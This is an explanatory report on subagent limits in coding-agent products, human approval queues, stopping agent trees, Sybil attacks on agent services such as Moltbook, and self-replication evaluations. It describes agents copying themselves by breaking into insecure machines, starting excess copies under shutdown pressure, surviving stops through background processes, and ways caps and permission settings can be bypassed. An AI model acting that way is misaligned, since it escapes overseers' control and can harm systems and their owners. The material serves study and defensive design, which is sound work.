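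Several of the limits have exceptions. If an agent in Claude Code tries to start a 21st subagent while 20 are running, it gets an error with an instruction not to retry. But Claude Code doesn't check the limit when an agent resumes a finished subagent, so a session could start 20 subagents, let them finish, start 20 more and then resume the first 20, leaving 40 running at once. Anthropic also turns the limit off in ultracode, a setting in which Claude Code plans a workflow for every substantial task. For workflows, users can set the number of concurrent agents from 1 to 256.

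OpenClaw also limits each parent to eight concurrent runs. By default, a parent reaches its limit of five active children first, so the limit on runs matters mainly if somebody raises the limit on children. A swarm, which is a group of subagents whose results OpenClaw collects together, has separate limits. It can have up to 50 active members, and up to 32 of them can run at once while the others wait.

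The Codex figures are the oldest and may no longer apply. In June, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. In July, a user in the forum thread *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning* described a new version of the subagent system with different settings. By September, OpenAI had added a level called Ultra, at which Codex can delegate work without being asked.

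### Five for each parent or twenty for the whole tree

The number per parent says little about how many agents can exist, because in OpenClaw each subagent gets its own allowance when it becomes a parent. The main agent can have five children, each child can have five, and so on down to depth 5:

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

| Maximum depth | Agents at that depth | Descendants in total |
|---|---|---|
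| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 125 | 155 |
| 4 | 625 | 780 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,905 |

Removing one generation cuts the total by about four fifths, so the depth setting does more than any small change in the number of children. In general, if each agent can have b children and the maximum depth is d, the total is

b + b² + … + bᵈ

OpenClaw lets operators raise the limit on children per agent to 20. If an operator also raised the limit on concurrent runs to 20, a depth of 5 would permit about 3.4 million descendants.

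The settings permit 3,905 subagents, but nobody has reported a tree of that size. An agent starts subagents only when a task seems to need them, and most tasks don't divide into five parts at each of five levels. The machine would probably run out of memory, or the user would reach a model provider's usage limit, long before the tree was full.

The number of agents on the machine can still exceed 3,905, because that figure leaves out swarms and every other session has its own allowance. OpenClaw acknowledges that its caps do not limit the total on a gateway, the program that runs all these sessions. Children also keep running when their parent times out. If the parent then stops counting as active, the agent above it could start a replacement, which could start five more children.

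Under a shared budget, an agent and all its descendants share one limit, so the total doesn't depend on depth. The clearest example is OpenAI's multi-agent feature, whose default limit of three counts children, grandchildren and anything deeper, but not the main agent. If one subagent starts two others, the main agent can't start any more until one of the three stops. Claude Code's limit of 20 also applies to the whole session. According to OpenOxide's *Agent Swarm*, an independent description of Codex's source code, the agents in a Codex session also share a limit of six.

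A shared budget protects reviewers much better than an allowance per parent, because an agent can't get more helpers by starting copies of itself. With an allowance per parent, it can. An OpenClaw agent can't start ten helpers directly, but it can start two children and have each start four, which makes ten.

With a shared budget, the agents still determine who gets the places. The first subagent to act could take most of the 20 places and leave its siblings with none. A product could prevent this by combining the two designs, with at most five children per parent and 20 descendants overall.

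### When every place belongs to a waiting parent

A shared budget can also cause a deadlock, in which all work stops because agents are waiting for each other. Suppose a budget has three places and the main agent starts three subagents, each of which needs a helper to finish its task. The helpers have to wait for places, but the subagents hold all three and can't finish until the helpers report back.

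Giving each parent its own allowance avoids the problem because a child never competes with its parent for a place. Codex's default depth of 1 also avoids it, because no subagent can have a child to wait for. The danger arises when a system combines nesting, a shared budget and a queue.

One remedy is for a parent to give up its place while it waits. In the example, the three parents would pause, their helpers would take the three places, and each parent would rejoin the queue when its helper finished. The system must then store the paused parents, and six agents exist although only three are active. If depth is unlimited, a chain of paused parents can grow without exceeding the budget. A paused parent's history may also disappear from the model's cache, the problem CONCUR was built to reduce.

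Another remedy is to reserve places by depth. With 20 places and three generations, a system might reserve ten for children, six for grandchildren and four for great-grandchildren. The great-grandchildren can't start other agents, so each eventually finishes and frees its place. The grandchildren can then get the helpers they need and finish, and so can the children. This works only if there is a maximum depth and at least one place for each generation. It also wastes capacity when the tree is shallow. A task that needs 20 children and no grandchildren can use only ten places.

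Claude Code avoids deadlock more simply, by refusing a new subagent when the budget is full instead of queuing it. The parent gets the refusal immediately and can do the work itself. This takes longer, but no agent waits for a slot that will never become free.

OpenAI describes its limit of three as a limit on active turns, which suggests that a subagent no longer counts toward it once its turn has ended. OpenAI does not specify whether a parent waiting for a message still counts. Its sample code works around a closely related deadlock. The developer's own program runs some of the tools, and over an ordinary web connection it receives the agents' requests for them only when OpenAI's response ends. If the main agent waits for a subagent that needs one of these tools, the response never ends, so the tool never runs and the subagent never finishes. The sample therefore includes an instruction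 for the main agent to end its turn after starting the subagents and to continue when the results arrive in the next request.

Users in *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, report that Codex often leaves a subagent's thread open after the subagent has finished. The limit counts open threads, so Codex may be unable to start another subagent even when none is working. The users recommend telling Codex to close each thread.

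OpenClaw handles lost subagents with something like a lease. If a run has no recorded end and the gateway can't confirm it is still active, the run stops counting toward its parent's limit after two hours, or after its own time limit plus a short grace period if that is longer. A crashed subagent could therefore take up one of its parent's five places for two hours.

### From a subagent to the person at the keyboard

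Suppose a developer runs Claude Code in the mode where the user approves risky actions, and asks it to review a change. The main agent starts a reviewer agent, which finds a possible bug and starts a verifier agent to confirm it. The verifier then tries to run a command that needs permission.

1. Claude Code shows the approval request in the developer's main session, along with the name of the subagent that sent it.
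2. The developer approves the command or presses Escape. Escape refuses this one command, and the verifier can carry on without it.
3. The verifier finishes and reports to the reviewer, which has been waiting for it.
4. The reviewer reports to the main agent, which has stayed available to the developer throughout.

The reviewer can't approve the command on the developer's behalf. Anthropic specifies that no message from another agent counts as the user's approval or changes a subagent's permission settings. Without this rule, a parent agent could tell its subagent that the user had agreed.

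The same person therefore receives requests from every generation. One unanswered request can also hold up more than one agent, since both the verifier and the reviewer keep their places while they wait. In a tree with three generations, a request from the deepest one could hold up three subagents.

The developer may know very little about the request. For example, they may have asked for a code review and now see a command from a verifier they have never heard of. Codex shows which thread a request comes from and lets the developer open that thread before answering. Opening it is worth the extra keystroke, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the earlier steps. But a developer running six agents may not often take the time.

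Some approvals also apply more widely than the developer might expect. If the developer allows a type of action for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies that permission to the main agent and every other subagent. A developer tired of prompts has an obvious reason to choose this option, and one decision about a verifier then covers up to 20 subagents.

When nobody is there to answer an approval request, Codex makes the action fail and returns the error to the parent agent. This is default-deny without a waiting period. Unlike a timeout in *SARC*, it doesn't end the run, so the parent can look for another way to do the task. But the other way may have the same effect as the refused action without needing approval.

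Claude Code has a mode that also refuses such actions automatically. In an interactive session, a workflow instead pauses until somebody answers its agents' permission prompts. If a developer starts one at six in the evening and goes home, a prompt at ten past six could hold it up until morning. Anthropic suggests that users avoid this by allowing the necessary tools before a long run. The agents can then keep working, but the user has approved the tools without seeing what the agents will do with them.

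### What a child inherits

A child agent should not normally have more access than its parent. If an agent without write access could start a child that had it, the parent could get around its own restriction by instructing the child to write.

Codex gives each subagent the parent's sandbox, the set of restrictions on which files and network connections the agent can use. It also copies any changes the user has made during the session. If the user has switched off approval prompts, subagents run without them too. These choices apply even if the file that defines a subagent sets different defaults, so an organisation can't assume that a cautious setting there will take effect.

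In Claude Code, when the main conversation is in auto mode or another mode with fewer permission prompts, subagents run in the same mode. When the main conversation is in manual mode, however, a subagent's definition can set a more permissive mode, except the one that skips permission checks altogether. For example, a project might define a subagent that edits files without asking, even though the main agent has to ask before every edit. A definition can also connect a subagent to outside tools that the main agent doesn't have.

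It can be reasonable to give a subagent a tool that its parent lacks. The parent may read web pages and bug reports that contain malicious instructions, so it can be safer to give a database password only to a subagent with a narrow task. GitHub Agentic Workflows separates access in a similar way, but its job with write access follows fixed rules, whereas a subagent is another language model that treats messages from its parent as ordinary directions for its task. The extra access is safe only if something other than the subagent limits what it can do, such as a rule that lets the database tool read but not write.

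The agent might also write the more permissive definition itself. Claude Code can create these files when a user asks for one, and it starts using a new or changed file within seconds. In manual mode, the user would have to approve the edit, but could miss the one line about permissions in a file that is mostly instructions.

OpenClaw gives a child agent a copy of the rules that apply to the person who made the request. If an operator later takes a tool away from that person, a child that is already running keeps its permission to use the tool, but changes to the gateway's general rules still apply to it. To withdraw a tool from every running agent at once, an operator should therefore change the general rules. Login details are harder to restrict because an agent can always fall back on credentials that all agents on the gateway share. According to OpenClaw, no setting prevents this.

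After a restart, OpenClaw checks that the person who authorised the work still has the necessary access before it lets a subagent continue. If that person has lost access, or the record is missing, the subagent does not resume, and OpenClaw does not substitute its own authority. This seems right, since otherwise an interruption could leave a subagent with more power than it had before.

Even strict inheritance limits only what each agent may do. In the agent sessions that OpenAI hosts for developers, up to six subagents by default inherit the main agent's outside tools and the credentials for them. If the main agent may send email, all six subagents may too, and the seven agents together can send seven times as much as the main agent alone. To prevent this, the tool would need a single rate limit shared by the main agent and all its subagents. Narrowing permissions at each handover, as Reid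 and colleagues recommend, would also help, because a subagent that only reads files doesn't need the email account.

### Limits built for cost and computing power

OpenAI advises Codex users to keep the depth at 1 unless they need more, because repeated delegation uses more tokens, takes longer, puts more load on the user's computer and is harder to predict. Anthropic says it limits workflows to 16 concurrent agents because of local resources, and it lowers the limit on machines with fewer processors. It also caps each run at 1,000 agents to stop runaway loops. OpenClaw's limit of five children is likewise meant to prevent one agent from starting far too many.

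None of these reasons concerns how much a person can review. The table below shows how much work these limits would create for a single reviewer if, as at the fifty-agent company, each agent made two requests an hour and each review took three minutes.

| Limit | Subagents | Requests an hour | Review time needed each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's multi-agent feature | 3 | 6 | 18 minutes |
| OpenClaw, depth 1 only | 5 | 10 | 30 minutes |
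| Codex | 6 | 12 | 36 minutes |
| Claude Code workflow | 16 | 32 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Claude Code subagents | 20 | 40 | 2 hours |
| OpenClaw, full tree | 3,905 | 7,810 | 390 hours |

A full-time reviewer could keep up with the limits of three, five and six, but would fall behind with the others. Twenty subagents that each work for 30 minutes between requests, and stop until they get a response, would spend about half their time waiting. A developer who can spend only 15 minutes an hour on approvals could serve about two subagents at 80% utilisation.

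The low limits match what one person can review by coincidence, and they would stop matching if the work changed. At ten minutes per review, six subagents would need two hours of review every hour. If a classifier settled nine in ten requests, 20 subagents would need 12 minutes of review an hour, but the full OpenClaw tree would still need 39 hours.

The total number of agents started also matters, at least when a person has to check the work at the end. If a workflow started all 1,000 of its permitted agents and each produced one change that took three minutes to review, reviewers would have 50 hours of work. If each agent ran for six minutes and 16 ran at a time, the run could finish in little more than six hours.

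Claude Code does warn users earlier, when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is expected to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the warning doesn't stop the run. Under a separate default guideline, the model should plan for fewer than ten agents, though it may exceed that if the task seems to need more. Both measures concern the run's size and token use, and neither takes into account how many requests are already waiting for the user.

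Users can set lower limits. In Claude Code, a single setting would reduce the 20 concurrent subagents to eight, the number that one full-time reviewer could serve in the example, although it would still not apply to ultracode. OpenClaw has no setting for the whole tree, so an operator has to combine the limits on children per parent and on depth. With two children per parent, a maximum depth of 2 permits six descendants, and a depth of 3 permits 14. Each additional session that the user opened would get the same allowance.

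### Stopping a tree of agents

If a user explicitly stops a parent agent in OpenClaw, OpenClaw also cancels its children and all their descendants. If the parent finishes normally or runs out of time, its children continue.

Letting child agents continue is reasonable when the parent has finished its own part and the rest of the work is still needed. It is riskier after a timeout, which an operator might have set to limit how long the work could run. In OpenClaw, a 15-minute limit on a parent doesn't guarantee that everything it started will have stopped by then.

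What OpenClaw stops also depends on the command. A user who types "/stop" in the chat cancels the session's work, clears its queues and stops the whole tree of active children. A general abort command for the chat, sent by another program, leaves the children running unless it names a particular run. Shell commands that a subagent deliberately started in the background keep running after OpenClaw stops the subagent.

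Restarting the gateway does not get rid of subagents either. Interrupted subagents resume after the restart if the person who authorised them still has access, so a runaway tree may be running again a few minutes later. Subagents that a user explicitly stopped do not resume.

Stopping a large tree of agents takes time, and agents that are still running may start others. Suppose an operator cancels 30 subagents one after another, and the last one starts a child just before it is cancelled. If the system works from a list made at the start, the child keeps running. A safer order is to block all new subagents first, cancel the existing ones, and then check whether any remain. OpenClaw does part of this by preventing waiting swarm members from starting while it stops the active ones. If it can't stop every subagent, it reports an error with the number it stopped and the number it failed to stop.

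Anthropic explains how to stop a single Claude Code subagent but not whether its descendants stop too. It does specify that a subagent stopped by the user stays stopped until the user resumes it, even if the main agent sends it a message. If the main agent stopped the subagent, a message from the main agent resumes it. The main agent therefore can't override the user's decision to stop a subagent, which is important if the main agent is causing the problem.

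When a user stops a workflow, it stays on the screen until all its agents' processes have ended, and the user can send the stop signal again in the meantime. Claude Code won't relaunch the workflow until then, so that two copies of the same agents don't run at the same time. Switching workflows off in the settings does not affect a run that has already started.

Codex users can ask the main agent to stop a subagent. This works only if the main agent is free to act and follows the instruction, which is not safe to assume in an emergency. OpenAI's multi-agent feature lets one agent interrupt another, but the interrupted agent keeps its history and can start again if it receives more work. OpenAI does not document, for either product, whether stopping a parent agent also stops the rest of the agents in its tree.

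Until the companies specify this, an operator who needs a reliable stop should end the whole session and check that its processes have gone. Withdrawing the agents' credentials would also help, because a surviving subagent can do much less harm without them. This also limits the harm from copies that the product never counted, such as one that an agent launched as a separate program.

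## Copies under new names: Moltbook and self-replication tests

Coding products can limit subagents because they start them and can link each one to a session. A website open to anyone's agents can track only the accounts they use. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, became popular in January 2026, and its number of accounts soon proved to be a poor measure of how many agents were using it.

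Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, an average of 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions of agents by running a simple loop. Wiz says in one place that registration had no rate limit and in another that it had limited guardrails, but any limit clearly had little effect. The average doesn't show how the agents were divided, and a few owners may have had most of them.

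The database already linked agents to owners, so Moltbook could have set a limit for each owner. But that limit would have been only as reliable as the list of owners, which held email addresses and handles from the social network X. One person can have several of each, so the 17,000 listed owners may have been fewer than 17,000 people. The site also could not tell an AI agent from a person running a script.

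On a social network, extra accounts mainly inflate the statistics and the votes. They do more harm where agents compete for something scarce.

### One owner with eleven agents

Suppose ten owners have one agent each and share six reviewers, who together can answer 120 requests an hour. Every agent always has a request waiting, and the queue gives each agent an equal turn, so each owner gets 12 reviews an hour.

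Then one owner registers ten more agents. Twenty agents now share the 120 reviews and get six each. The owner with 11 agents gets 66 reviews an hour, and the other nine owners get six each. With Moltbook's average of 88 agents, that owner would get about 109, and the others just over one each. In general, if there are n owners and all but one have a single agent, the owner with m agents gets this share of the reviews:

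m ÷ (m + n − 1)

The other owners can respond by registering more agents. If all ten have 11 agents, each owner is back to 12 reviews an hour, but there are now 110 agents, and each agent gets about one review an hour. Any owner who then went back to one agent while the others kept 11 would get only 1.2 reviews an hour.

Counting by owner removes the gain from extra agents, because each owner gets one turn in ten however many agents they have. The owner with 11 agents gets 12 reviews an hour in total, the same as each of the other owners.

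The fifty-agent company can do this easily because it issues every agent's credentials and can record its department. An open service first has to find out whether two accounts have the same owner.

### Douceur's result on false identities

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that it is practically impossible to stop one participant from posing as many in a large network unless a central authority vouches for the participants. The paper is about computers that share storage or other work, but the argument applies to any system that identifies its participants only by the messages they send.

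Without an authority, a system can test newcomers itself or rely on existing members to vouch for them. A test has to involve a task that one participant could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle or storing a large amount of data. Douceur proves four limits on these methods.

1. An attacker with more resources can pass more often. If an ordinary laptop has to be able to solve the puzzle in a minute, someone with the power of a thousand laptops can present a thousand identities.
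2. If the system tests newcomers at different times, even one laptop can present any number of identities. It solves a puzzle, registers, and starts again, up to 1,440 times a day.
3. If three members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, three dishonest members can vouch for any number of invented ones.
4. If members test newcomers at different times, a single weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of three. With 100 honest members, that makes 33 identities with three vouchers each.

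The methods therefore work only if all participants have nearly the same resources, the whole system tests everyone at once, and a newcomer needs more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest or faulty members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system. They look even less realistic for AI agents, since some owners have a laptop and others a data centre, and new agents arrive all day.

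Storage is a partial exception to the second limit. The system can keep checking pieces of the stored data, so an attacker can't reuse the same disk for the next identity. But the test must fill most of each participant's disk, which leaves little room for useful work.

The result doesn't rule out making false identities harder to create, or relying on an organisation that wasn't set up to certify identities. A service that requires a phone number, for example, relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. Douceur warns that such a system can fail when the organisation it relies on changes its rules for unrelated reasons.

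### Quotas, fees and credentials

The most direct remedy is a quota for each verified owner, which gives each of the ten owners 12 reviews an hour. The main difficulty is verifying the owners. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that ensuring each participant has only one identity usually requires a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive and slow in a large system. The verifying authority also has to find and cancel lost and stolen identities. Organisations are harder to count, because a company with several subsidiaries could be one owner or many.

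A fee for each request doesn't require the service to know who the owner is. At €1 a request, 66 reviews cost €66 whether they come from one agent or from 11, so using extra names doesn't save the owner money. An owner with more money can still buy most of the reviewers' time. A one-off fee for each new agent is weaker. If registering an agent costs €10, the owner in the example pays €100 for ten more and gains 54 reviews an hour for as long as they run.

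The service can also take a deposit and return it if the request turns out to be reasonable. This costs honest owners little, but reviewers have to spend more time deciding which requests were reasonable. Owners can also reuse a returned deposit for another name, so deposits limit how many names an owner can use at once, but not how many they can use over a year.

Fees seem better suited to computing power than to human review. A service can spend the revenue on more processors fairly quickly, but it may need months to find and train another reviewer, and until then the fee only changes who gets the reviews.

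A proof-of-personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has no other credential of the same kind. An issuer might check a passport or scan an iris before granting one. The service can then give each holder the same share without keeping a list of names. However, people can lend or sell their credentials. If each credential brings in 12 reviews an hour and rents for €20 a month, an owner who needs 66 reviews an hour can rent five more credentials and have 72. The credential also doesn't show whether the holder's agents are safe.

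If each agent has an identifier tied to a named owner, as Reid and colleagues recommend, a service can stop all of that owner's agents together. Identifiers alone don't limit how many agents can act, because all 11 agents in the example could have valid ones, so they must be combined with a quota or a fee.

Identifiers also fail if others can steal them. Moltbook gave each agent a secret token, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes as effectively the agent's proof of identity. The exposed database contained about 1.5 million readable tokens, and anyone who copied one could act as the agent it belonged to. If Moltbook had counted agents' actions toward a limit for each owner, a thief could have used up someone else's limit.

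A quota per verified owner is probably the best starting point for allocating reviewers' time, because it is the only one of these remedies that directly sets each owner's share. As in *Flow-by-Flow*, a service could charge for requests beyond the quota, at least when reviewers have time to spare.

### Splitting one job into many

An owner may also split a long job into short ones and submit them under different names to get the whole job done sooner. *Split-Proof Probabilistic Scheduling* (Moulin, 2005) studies this problem in queues where the operator can see how long a job is but not whose it is.

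Suppose a single reviewer has a 30-minute job from Ana and a 10-minute job from Ben, and takes the shortest job first. Ben's job finishes after 10 minutes and Ana's after 40. If Ana splits hers into four 7.5-minute jobs, they all go before Ben's, so she finishes after 30 minutes and he finishes after 40.

A per-job fee can remove Ana's gain from splitting her job. Suppose the fee equals what four minutes of waiting is worth to the job's owner. Splitting would save Ana ten minutes of waiting but add three fees, worth 12 minutes to her, so she is better off leaving the job whole.

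But the fee gives owners a reason to merge jobs. Two owners with one-minute jobs could send them as a single job, save one fee, and wait at most a minute longer. In *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* (2007), Moulin proves that no system of payments can prevent both splitting and merging in this kind of queue. Payments that prevent splitting also fail several simple tests of fairness. In the example, the fee may be unfair because somebody with a one-minute job pays the same as Ana.

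A random order can prevent both. *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* (Moulin, 2008) describes a rule that fills the order from last to first. At each step, it draws one of the remaining jobs at random, with probability proportional to the job's length.

Ana's job takes 30 of the 40 minutes, so she has a 75% chance of going last and finishing after 40 minutes. Otherwise, she finishes after 30. Her average finishing time is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 30, or 37.5 minutes. If she splits the job into four, there is still a 75% chance that one of the pieces goes last, so her average is still 37.5 minutes.

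Ana can still delay Ben by splitting her job. If she leaves it whole, he finishes after 17.5 minutes on average. If she splits it into four, each piece has a better than even chance of going before his job, and his average rises to about 27 minutes. The rule removes Ana's reason to split her job, but it doesn't protect Ben if she splits it anyway. It also relies on owners caring only about their average wait, and an owner with an urgent request may not accept a draw that could put it last.

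The results are for a single server, but the fifty-agent company has six reviewers. Banerjee and Trudeau (2026), in *Queueing and Scheduling Problems with Multiple Servers*, find that several mathematical properties used to share waiting costs fail with more than one server, unless the operator can divide jobs into pieces of any size. They don't test whether owners gain by splitting jobs. With six reviewers, owners also have an honest reason to split a job, since six people can read a 30-minute change in five minutes if it divides evenly. A rule that discouraged all splitting would slow down these reviews.

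### Privacy and people without credentials

Tying every request to a named person lets the service build a record of what that person's agents do, and that record can leak. Moltbook's database exposed agent owners' email addresses and private messages between agents, some of which contained passwords for other services.

The best reply is that a queue's operator only has to know whether two agents have the same owner, not who the owner is. An issuer could check a person's passport once and give them a different code for each service. Each service would always get the same code for that person, so they couldn't register there twice, but two services couldn't compare codes to track them.

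This protects people from the service but not necessarily from the issuer, which may keep the passport records. It also makes it harder to find the owner of an agent that has done damage. An issuer could agree to reveal a name only under a court order, but it would then have to keep a record linking names to codes, which could also leak. A company that runs its own agents can avoid most of this by charging departments instead of individuals.

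Another objection is that verification shuts people out. Some have no passport or can't afford a deposit, and others reasonably refuse an iris scan. The service could accept several kinds of proof, but each one it adds gives a person another way to register twice.

A shared allowance for unverified agents would help a little. Suppose the service reserves 12 of the 120 reviews an hour for all unverified agents. The ten verified owners then get 10.8 each. An attacker with a thousand invented names could fill the unverified queue but couldn't use any of the other 108 reviews. Honest people without credentials would still share their queue with that attacker, so the allowance protects them less than it protects the verified owners.

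### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

Owners chose to register the extra agents discussed so far. An agent might also make copies without its owner's knowledge. To copy itself completely, it needs its model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the software that runs the model as an agent, and a machine powerful enough to run both. Agents that use a commercial model over the internet normally can't reach its weights, but they can still start another session with the same account if the account allows it.

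RepliBench is a set of 20 tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute that measures the skills an AI model needs to make a full copy of itself. The tests cover obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the copy, and keeping it running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests, normally with ten attempts at each task. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

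Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install the copy and keep it running. The tests also simplify the tasks and score each one separately. If success at one stage had no effect on the next, an agent that succeeded at each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four about 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions and had seen no evidence of them trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

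*SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, found similar overall rates. Eight models tried five tasks each in a controlled command-line environment and succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (May 2026) tested the whole process at once by telling agents to break into a deliberately insecure computer and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

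| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues report the rates without refusals, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do. The last column is closer to what would happen if someone gave a model the instruction. Refusals make a large difference for GPT-5.4 but almost none for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months, and both companies have since released stronger models.

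The researchers also let one agent start a chain of copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first of four computers, and each new copy went on to break into the next computer. The third copy was running after 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention. A chain is therefore possible, but in separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. At those rates, with one attempt at each step, about one chain in a thousand would reach a third copy.

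The target computers each had one easy flaw and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who had independently found the flaw in Moltbook's database, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the results would look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. The agents were also following instructions, so the test doesn't show whether any of them would copy themselves unprompted.

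Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that covert spread of large models would be easy to detect for now because they need so much computing power and storage, although better hardware could change this. Even the smaller Qwen model in the chain needed a data-centre processor for each copy.

Hintze also built very small models that reproduce with changes. Each one produces a short program that trains a new model to produce the same program. In three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies of the parent's, and all the altered ones failed. In a longer version of the program, some harmless changes passed to the next generation. Reproducing a large model by having it teach a new one isn't practical yet, but if it became practical, a service couldn't count copies by looking for identical files.

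Developers' safety policies now give self-replication less weight than before. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic removed it from the capabilities that trigger a certain level of safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release.

### Starting more copies than the task needs

For a company that rations its reviewers, the more likely problem is an agent that starts too many copies of itself on machines it is allowed to use. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for this in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. Each model worked as an agent on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes and attempted each of two tasks ten times.

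In the first task, the agent ran a service with too many incoming requests and had to bring the load back to a healthy level. It could do so by starting copies of itself, though the instructions didn't mention copies. In the second task, the agent had to keep its service available while an automated process shut copies down to save resources.

The main measure, the overuse rate, is the share of trials in which an agent started more copies than the task required. Zhang and colleagues also add up the copies over all the trials, and combine the two measures in a risk score:

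risk = R × (0.5 × overuse rate + 0.5 × S)

R is the share of trials in which the agent started at least one copy. S is the total number of copies, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that starts copies only when it needs them gets a score near 0, even if it starts some in every trial.

| Model | Overuse rate, heavy load | Copies in ten trials, heavy load | Overuse rate, shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
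| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 20 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 20 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38 | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 100% | 44 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 66 | 0% |

Under heavy load, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both solved the problem in every trial, but Qwen started more than three times as many copies, even though two per trial were evidently enough. GPT-4o overused resources in only one trial, but if it started no more than two copies in each of the others, it started at least 20 in that one. A limit based on average use would therefore have given little warning.

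The order of the models nearly reverses in the second task. An agent that behaves well under heavy load may start far too many copies when something keeps shutting them down. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the agent responding to a threat to its survival. A simpler explanation is that the agent had instructions to keep its service available and no limit on copies, so starting extra ones was a sensible precaution. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

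Some figures for this second task are also odd. Qwen2.5-72B started copies in 80% of the trials, yet its total number of copies is zero. Qwen3-32B has a higher risk score without step-by-step reasoning (0.85) than with it (0.70), and the researchers conclude that reasoning makes agents safer. But its overuse rate is 40% without reasoning and 70% with it, and under the paper's formula the score without reasoning can't be above 0.70. Some of these numbers are probably in the wrong rows.

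The most useful test for anyone who sets limits added one sentence to the heavy-load task, telling agents they were not permitted to use any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and o4-mini made them in 20% of trials, down from 90%. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still made them in 90%. The paper states that the Claude models complied perfectly, but its table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial.

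Adding a threat to shut the agent down raised o4-mini's rate from 20% to 30%. That is a change from two trials in ten to three, which could easily be chance. All these models are at least a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the test shows that a written instruction can work completely on one model and fail on the next one from the same company.

### Keeping the count out of the agents' reach

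A company can avoid relying on such instructions by treating the ability to start a copy as a privileged tool. A program that the agents can't change would handle each request as follows.

1. An agent asks the program to start a copy.
2. The program looks up the agent's owner, the number of agents the owner already has running, and what is left of the owner's budget.
3. If there is room, the program starts the copy and gives it a temporary credential tied to the same owner. Otherwise, it refuses.
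4. The approval queue and the company's tools accept only these credentials and charge every request to the owner.
5. When the copy stops or its credential expires, the program frees its place.

This applies one shared budget to all of an owner's agents, whatever their names or sessions. Some coding products apply such a budget to a single session.

A person shouldn't have to approve every copy. If each of the fifty agents asked to start one, reviewers would spend two and a half hours on the requests, at three minutes each. It makes more sense for the program to approve copies within the owner's budget and refuse the rest, and for people to decide only when an owner asks for a larger budget.

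An agent may still start a copy that the program doesn't know about. If that copy has no credential, it can't use the tools or send approval requests. If it borrows its parent's credential, its requests count against the same owner. Either way, the owner gets no extra reviews, though the copy may use computing power. The company should therefore also cap each owner's processor use and spending on commercial models, which works even when nobody can tell which programs are copies.

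The count is useful only if agents can't change it. Fortune (2026) reports that anyone on the internet, not just logged-in users, could read and change Moltbook's database. A quota stored there would have been as easy to alter as a post. The fifty-agent company should keep its count on a system that its agents have no credentials for. If that system fails, it is safer to let existing agents finish and refuse new copies until it works again.

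Counting by owner doesn't stop agents with different owners from working together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had assumed were isolated from one another during a test together attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company that relies on agents being separate therefore has to block the ways they could communicate, and also limit total activity in case they find a way to communicate anyway.

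A total limit is also necessary because the number of owners can grow, as the number of contributors did at DataFusion. If the six reviewers served a hundred verified owners instead of ten, each owner would get 1.2 reviews an hour, the same as the owner who kept a single agent while everyone else had 11. The service would then need more reviewers or a waiting list for owners.
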